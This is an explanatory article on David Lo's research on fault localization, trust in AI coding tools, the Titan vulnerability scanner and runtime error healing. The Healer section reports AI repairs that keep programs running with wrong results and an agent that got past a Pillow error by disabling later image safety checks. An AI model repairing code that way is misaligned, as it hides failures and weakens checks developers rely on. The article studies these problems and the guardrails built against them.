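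Lo and his co-authors repeated the test with professionals in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016). They recruited 36 developers from two Chinese outsourcing companies. Two of the researchers were also affiliated with one of the companies. Each developer had three to four years of experience and tried to fix four bugs in about three hours. The study used 16 bugs from four Defects4J projects, each with 22,000 to 96,000 lines of code.

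The researchers made their own lists of ten suspicious lines instead of using a real fault localization tool, and chose where the faulty line appeared. One group of developers received "accurate" lists, with the fault at a random position in the top five. Another received "mediocre" lists, with the fault between sixth and tenth place. The third group had only the ordinary debugging functions of Eclipse, a program for writing Java code. The developers did not know how accurate their lists were.

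| Group | Attempts that fixed the bug | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate lists | 98% | 11.4 minutes |
| Mediocre lists | 94% | 16.4 minutes |
| No lists | 77% | 26.5 minutes |

The differences in time between the groups were statistically significant. The averages leave out failed attempts, and the group without lists failed in 11 of 48 attempts, so the true benefit may be larger than the difference in average times. In one bug, the program lost precision when it divided a whole number by two. None of the three developers without a list fixed it. One of them suspected a loss of precision but could not tell which of the many calculations was at fault. All three with accurate lists fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes.

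The developers' behaviour also fits the survey. Three quarters of those with lists checked the first five lines in order, but only a third went on to the sixth. Some said they stopped trusting the list if the fault was not near the top.

The two experiments are compatible. Tarantula ranked Parnin and Orso's two faults 7th and 83rd, so neither ranking would have met the practitioners' standard. Xia and colleagues showed that a good list saves time, but their lists always contained the fault, which no real tool could guarantee. Their study gives researchers a reason to improve fault localization, but it does not show that the tools of 2016 were good enough.

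### The MSR award and new directions

MSR gave Lo its 2025 Foundational Contribution Award, which covers a body of work, and praised him for "transforming bug and test data into insights and automation". He has not won any of the conference's annual awards for its most influential papers, but he shared a distinguished paper award there in 2020 for using machine learning to curate software vulnerabilities.

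The Microsoft survey won a Test-of-Time award from FSE in 2025. The CV published by Singapore Management University also lists a Test-of-Time award from ISSRE in 2022, a similar award from SANER in 2022 and a Most Influential Paper award from QRS in 2025. The machine learning bug study appeared at ISSRE, and the defect prediction paper at QRS, ten years before those conferences gave their awards, but the CV does not name the winning paper for any of the three.

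In his MSR award talk, Lo proposed a new direction for each kind of mining. For insight, he turned from bug archives to collections of large language models, where researchers can look for hidden relationships between models. For automation, he proposed generating artificial data for repair tools to learn from, in addition to collecting past fixes. This could help with bugs that have few precedents, which gave the 2016 tool little to learn from.

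## Trust in AI that writes and checks code

By 2023, many programmers used AI in their daily work, and the doubts Lo had found in his surveys now applied to widely used products. In a paper that year on the future of AI for software engineering (AI4SE), Lo argued that the field's two main remaining problems were trust and synergy. By synergy, he meant that a person and a tool should achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone.

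### Too little trust and too much

Programmers do not adopt tools they distrust, and Lo thought they had reason to distrust AI tools. In 2022, researchers found security flaws in many of Copilot's code snippets. A year later, others found that ChatGPT's code often crashed or failed to compile, especially on tasks too new to have been in its training data. ChatGPT's performance also varied over time, which makes it hard to learn when to rely on it. Lo warned that enthusiasm for AI4SE could fade, as enthusiasm for AI had in the "AI winters", the periods of disappointment between the 1970s and the mid-2000s.

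Too much trust is also harmful. Novices may expect flawless results, and language models make this worse because their mistakes are well written. Lo cited a study in which ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were almost as fluent as people's but often much less useful. He therefore wanted programmers' trust to match what a tool can do, which sometimes means lowering it.

Lo also expected trust to grow unevenly. Small gains in accuracy may not increase trust until a tool crosses a threshold, such as the top-five standard from his fault localization survey, after which people start to rely on it. He concluded that researchers should keep improving accuracy even when they see no gain in trust. This advice is hard to test because researchers can't easily tell whether a tool that is still below the threshold will ever reach it.

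Even a trusted tool can fail to help. Experts may not need it, or it may interrupt them while they are concentrating, as Microsoft's Clippy assistant did. People also dislike changing their routines. Most research tools in 2023 handled one small task, such as spotting duplicate bug reports, while programmers think about larger goals that involve many tasks. Lo cites a study at Adobe in which experienced programmers demanded more of a bug-locating tool than junior ones did. One remedy he suggests is to show experts only the suggestions that are likely to meet their standard.

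Lo treats the longer-term division of labour between programmers and AI agents as an assignment problem. Suppose a programmer scores 9 for design and 8 for testing, while an AI agent scores 5 and 7. The programmer is better at both, but the team does best if the programmer designs and the agent tests (9 + 7 = 16, against 8 + 5 = 13 the other way round). Someone would have to measure those scores first, and the scores change as people gain experience and developers release new models.

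### Nine strategies for earning trust

Lo's roadmap has nine strategies for trust and six for synergy. The first trust strategy is for researchers to find out what makes programmers trust a tool, using experiments and field studies as well as surveys, because programmers may be wrong about their own reasons. The second is to prevent misplaced trust by detecting hallucinations (plausible but false output), testing tools repeatedly and setting up audits.

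Four strategies concern intrinsic trustworthiness, a tool's ability to give accurate results and explain them. Lo wants researchers to build more accurate tools and to measure what affects trust, such as how many false alarms a user sees before the first real problem. He also wants explanations that suit the task and the user's experience. The fourth and most demanding strategy is for tools to support their recommendations with arguments, evidence and, where possible, guarantees.

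Lo gives the example of a tool that warns of a security vulnerability. It explains the warning by citing similar code fragments on GitHub that experienced programmers changed to remove a known type of weakness. Such similarity can be misleading, so the tool also generates a test input that exploits the flaw. The programmer can run this input and see the attack succeed without trusting the model that produced it. However, failing to find such an input does not prove that the code is safe.

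The last three strategies concern extrinsic trustworthiness, which covers compliance with outside rules and resistance to attack. Companies need to know that code they send to an AI service will not resurface in another customer's suggestions. Lo proposes, among other solutions, compressing models so that they run on a company's own machines. He also wants tools to respect software licences, for example by comparing each suggestion with licensed code before a programmer accepts it. He calls for a full assessment of security threats, and his group has published several studies of attacks on code models.

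### From tools to workmates

If researchers solved these problems, Lo expected a change he calls Software Engineering 2.0, in which people and AI agents build software as one team. The agents would be "smart workmates" instead of smart tools because they would have responsible autonomy. People could leave an agent to do a task because they had good reason to expect it to act responsibly, as they would expect of a colleague. Agents could work as assistants, peers, or managers who plan and coordinate. They would also interact with one another and adjust when people or other agents joined or left the team.

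Lo divided the route into two phases but gave no dates. In the first, AI tools become "power" tools, which work smoothly across many tasks but still need close supervision. In the second, they gradually become workmates. He wrote that the length of the second phase would depend on how soon people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He noted that forecasts for AGI ranged from a few years to several decades.

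By late 2026, coding agents could do far more without help than Lo's "power" tools. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described a larger job, in which Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated the Bun project's code, about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, so the engineer cannot have read every line closely.

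These agents have much of the autonomy that Lo reserved for his second phase, but neither report shows that they act responsibly. If a model fails half of its 27-hour tasks, someone still has to find out which ones failed. Lo expected people to grant tools autonomy once the tools had earned trust, but programmers have handed over large jobs while research on how to check the results continues.

Lo also wrote that Software Engineering 2.0 would need new legal, ethical and economic foundations. The law may have to settle who is responsible when people and agents work together, and privacy and copyright rules may need to change. He named job losses among programmers as a possible harm, and left open how vendors of agents would make money. The paper proposes no specific rules on these issues. It treats AGI as a question of timing and does not discuss wider dangers from advanced AI.

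### TrustedSEERs and Titan

Lo adapted parts of the roadmap from his grant proposal for TrustedSEERs (Trusted Software Engineering Expert Advisors), a project to build AI advisers that help engineers maintain and upgrade software. Singapore's National Research Foundation funds the project with S$3,214,978, according to the CV published by Singapore Management University. Lo told Jones, who wrote about the project for the university's research office in February 2023, that larger models trained on larger and noisier data could bring only limited progress. He expected more from data that is relevant, complete and consistently labelled. The project also covers explanations, privacy and copyright. Jones's article describes plans rather than results because the project was only starting.

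Titan, which looks for security vulnerabilities in source code, has reported results. It began with S$3,877,744 from Singapore's Smart Nation Group and was intended for GovTech, the agency that runs the government's digital services. Lo told Jones in 2024 that existing scanners raised many false alarms and missed many real flaws. His team planned a specialised model that would run locally, partly because of concerns about sending code to outside companies.

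Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe the system that the team built. Their first attempt, a single model that did the whole job, produced too many false alarms to manage. They replaced it with a series of modules that examine each function, or method, when a programmer changes it:

1. The Matcher compares the function with a database of known vulnerable ones. If a language model confirms that a match is genuine, Titan issues a warning at once.
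2. The Filter examines functions that did not match. The team trained this model on pairs of sound and misleading explanations of the same code, and it gives its reasoning along with a verdict. Functions that it considers safe leave the process here.
3. The Inspector stages a mock trial of the rest. One AI agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author would, a third summarises the exchange and a fourth decides.
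4. In the version for GovTech, an Adapter retrains the models using false alarms from early use there.

The Filter is not enough on its own. Calibration cut its false positive rate, the share of safe functions that it flags, from 28% to 20%, while it still caught over 77% of the vulnerable ones. But most code is safe, so false alarms can still outnumber real finds. In a batch of 1,000 safe functions and 100 vulnerable ones, the Filter would raise about 200 false alarms and catch about 77 vulnerable functions. The Inspector could remove many of the false alarms, but it needs several model calls per function, so the team saves money by running it after the Filter.

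Zhang and colleagues judge Titan by a score called F0.3, which combines precision (P, the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (R, the share of vulnerabilities found) and gives precision more weight:

F0.3 = 1.09 × P × R / (0.09 × P + R)

The team prefers the F0.3 score, which gives precision more weight than recall, because developers who see too many false alarms start to ignore the tool. A tool with 80% precision and 40% recall has an F0.3 of 0.74, and one with the figures reversed has 0.42. The more common F1 score rates both at 0.53. Developers may also dismiss a correct warning if they spot faulty reasoning in its explanation. The team found that training the model to reason soundly made this less common, but gave no figure.

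By March 2026, Titan had analysed code from more than 127,000 GitHub repositories and found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which the projects' developers confirmed and fixed. CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, lists 118 of them. Titan's developers rate 35% of the 203 as critical and describe 91% as fairly easy to exploit. These results are strong evidence that Titan finds real flaws, but the article does not give the total number of warnings, so readers cannot tell how often they are right. The search of public code used only Titan's first three modules, so it did not test the version adapted for GovTech.

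A second phase began on 1 March 2026, according to the TITAN Project. The first phase examined functions one at a time, so it could miss flaws that arise from how several functions interact. The new two-year project tracks these interactions across files and generates patches, according to Singapore Management University's *External Research Grants*. The team also plans to study how developers respond to its reports.

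### What users praise and criticise

Lo's group has also studied what programmers think of assistants they already use. In *“My productivity is boosted, but ...” Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), they analysed reviews of add-ons for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing code. They identified 1,085 AI add-ons among the 66,053 in its online store and chose 32 with many installations or reviews. From 5,259 reviews of at least ten words, they drew a random sample of 361. Two researchers labelled the topics in each review and recorded whether the user liked or disliked each one.

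Of users' comments on their productivity, 90% were positive, but only 19% of those on dependability, which included crashes, privacy and ethics, were positive and 77% were negative. The second most common complaint overall was about AI ethics, such as companies charging for models they had trained on open-source code. All seven comments about predictability were negative, and most of these users said the assistant had damaged their existing code.

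Another frequent complaint was that assistants often failed to find relevant code in other files or lost track of earlier exchanges, though they generally understood the code in front of them. Only 38% of comments about how assistants handled context were positive. Better access to a project's files might therefore help more than a better grasp of code.

Of 15 reviewers who identified themselves as junior developers, 14 found their assistant helpful, while two of five experienced developers saw little value in it. These numbers are very small, though experienced staff were also more critical in the Microsoft survey. People who post reviews may differ from other users. Lyu and colleagues collected their list of add-ons in November 2024, before agents could do day-long tasks, so some complaints may be out of date.

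Yunbo Lyu, a doctoral student of Lo's, has also studied the people who build agents. In a thesis proposal at Singapore Management University, *Effective AI for Software Engineering* (2026), Lyu reports that cheaper coding shifts the bottlenecks in engineering work rather than removing them.

### Programs that recover with the wrong answer

Healer, a tool from Lo's group, shows how an AI system can appear to succeed when it has not. *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which is designed to keep programs running when they would otherwise crash. When a program hits an error its programmer did not plan for, Healer pauses it and sends a language model the code, the error message and the current values of the variables. The model writes a short piece of code to correct those values, Healer runs it, and the program continues from the next line. In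 one example, a program that collects system logs would have crashed because it tried to create a folder that already existed. Healer's code chose a new folder name, which saved the logs. The original bug stays in the program for someone to fix later.

The researchers tested Healer on 1,185 errors in small programs, checking whether each program kept running and whether it then gave the correct result. With GPT-4, programs kept running in 72.8% of cases but gave the correct result in only 39.6%. Zhensu Sun summarizes the finding in the abstract of *Balancing Efficiency and Developer Needs for Sustainable AI-Supported Software Development* (2026), a Singapore Management University doctoral thesis supervised by Lo, writing that such repair reports about twice as many recoveries as it achieves. Unlike a crash, a program that continues with bad data may not alert the user to the problem.

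A smaller test used 47 errors from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that the team chose because GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training. Healer kept 76.6% of these programs running, about the same share as in the earlier test, but only 17.0% gave correct results. Sun and colleagues concluded that prior exposure to the test problems had made a negligible difference. The 76.6% figure fits that conclusion much better than the 17.0% figure does, although the low rate of correct results may only mean that these problems were harder.

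GPT-4 is now an old model. In September 2026, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, tested newer ones on 265 errors from 18 real software projects, where a repair may depend on code in many files. A result counted as correct if the program passed the relevant test. The best of their 12 combinations of tool and model was OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6-Terra:

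| Errors | Model | Kept running | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,185 in small programs | GPT-4 | 72.8% | 39.6% |
| 47 from LiveCodeBench | GPT-4 | 76.6% | 17.0% |
| 265 in real projects | GPT-5.6-Terra | 38.1% | 28.7% |

The tests differ too much to show how far the models have improved. In the newest test, however, about three quarters of the programs that kept running also passed, so an apparent recovery was more often real.

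A repair can pass a test and still be unsafe. In one case, an agent got past an error in Pillow, an image library, by changing a setting to let the library accept incomplete files. The program continued, but the new setting also switched off some later checks on images. Tan and colleagues built a guardrail called HealGuard to catch such side effects. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting files or running security checks, and HealGuard traces whether anything the repair changed could affect them.

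HealGuard flagged 95 of the 545 repairs that had passed their tests. In a separate trial with 342 unsafe cases and 342 safe ones, it caught every unsafe case but also flagged 68.42% of the safe ones. That is far too many false alarms by the Titan team's standard for warnings. The consequences are different here, though, because a false alarm from HealGuard can block a harmless repair and let the program crash, as it would have without the repair.

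### How to test an agent, and when to believe it

In a June 2026 keynote, whose abstract EASE published, Lo called on researchers to evaluate code models and agents with more realism, rigor and relevance. Realism means replacing simple benchmarks with tasks that have the complexity and constraints of professional work. Rigor means measuring qualities such as security and speed as well as whether the code works. Relevance means studying how people use the tools in practice. Researchers can repeat the first two kinds of test often, but studies of actual use require more resources, so Lo would reserve them for selected questions.

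The research on Healer illustrates the first two. Moving from small programs to real projects made the test more realistic, and a smaller share of programs kept running. Checking for side effects then exposed risks in repairs that had passed. The reviews of coding assistants come closer to relevance, but they record opinions rather than how well the work turned out.

In April 2025, Lo gave a keynote at a workshop on responsible AI engineering, listed by ICSE 2025 as *Keynote 2 by David Lo* (2025). His talks listed in ACM's *Available Speakers in Singapore* include one on trustworthy cooperation between people and AI in Software Engineering 2.0 and one on reducing the energy that code models use.

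In *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), Abhik Roychoudhury, a professor at NUS, and three co-authors ask why people trust a colleague's code more than a model's when both contain bugs. Part of their answer is that a colleague has a reputation and can answer questions or take the blame. An AI agent lacks this standing, so they want it to earn trust through checks that provide evidence for each piece of code.

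Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI-written code more trustworthy. An agent can write tests along with its code and compare the two. It can infer what each function is meant to do and use this to justify its changes. For stronger assurance, it can write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and a separate program then verifies the proof. Guardrails can filter out malicious requests and scan the generated code for vulnerabilities.

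The published version, *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (April 2026), still names trust as the main barrier to adoption. It predicts that programming, which for fifty years has been concerned with managing ever larger systems, will be increasingly concerned with trust. In 2026, Roychoudhury also won a National Research Foundation grant for a project on this shift, under the scheme that funds TrustedSEERs.

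Lo's vulnerability example rests on the same idea, that a programmer should be able to check evidence instead of simply trusting the model. But Lo also wants to know how programmers decide what to trust and whether a tool fits their work, which no proof can settle, while Roychoudhury and colleagues concentrate on the code. Their proposal to infer each function's purpose has the same weakness as mining specifications from existing code. If the specification describes a bug, a proof would only confirm that the new code preserves it.
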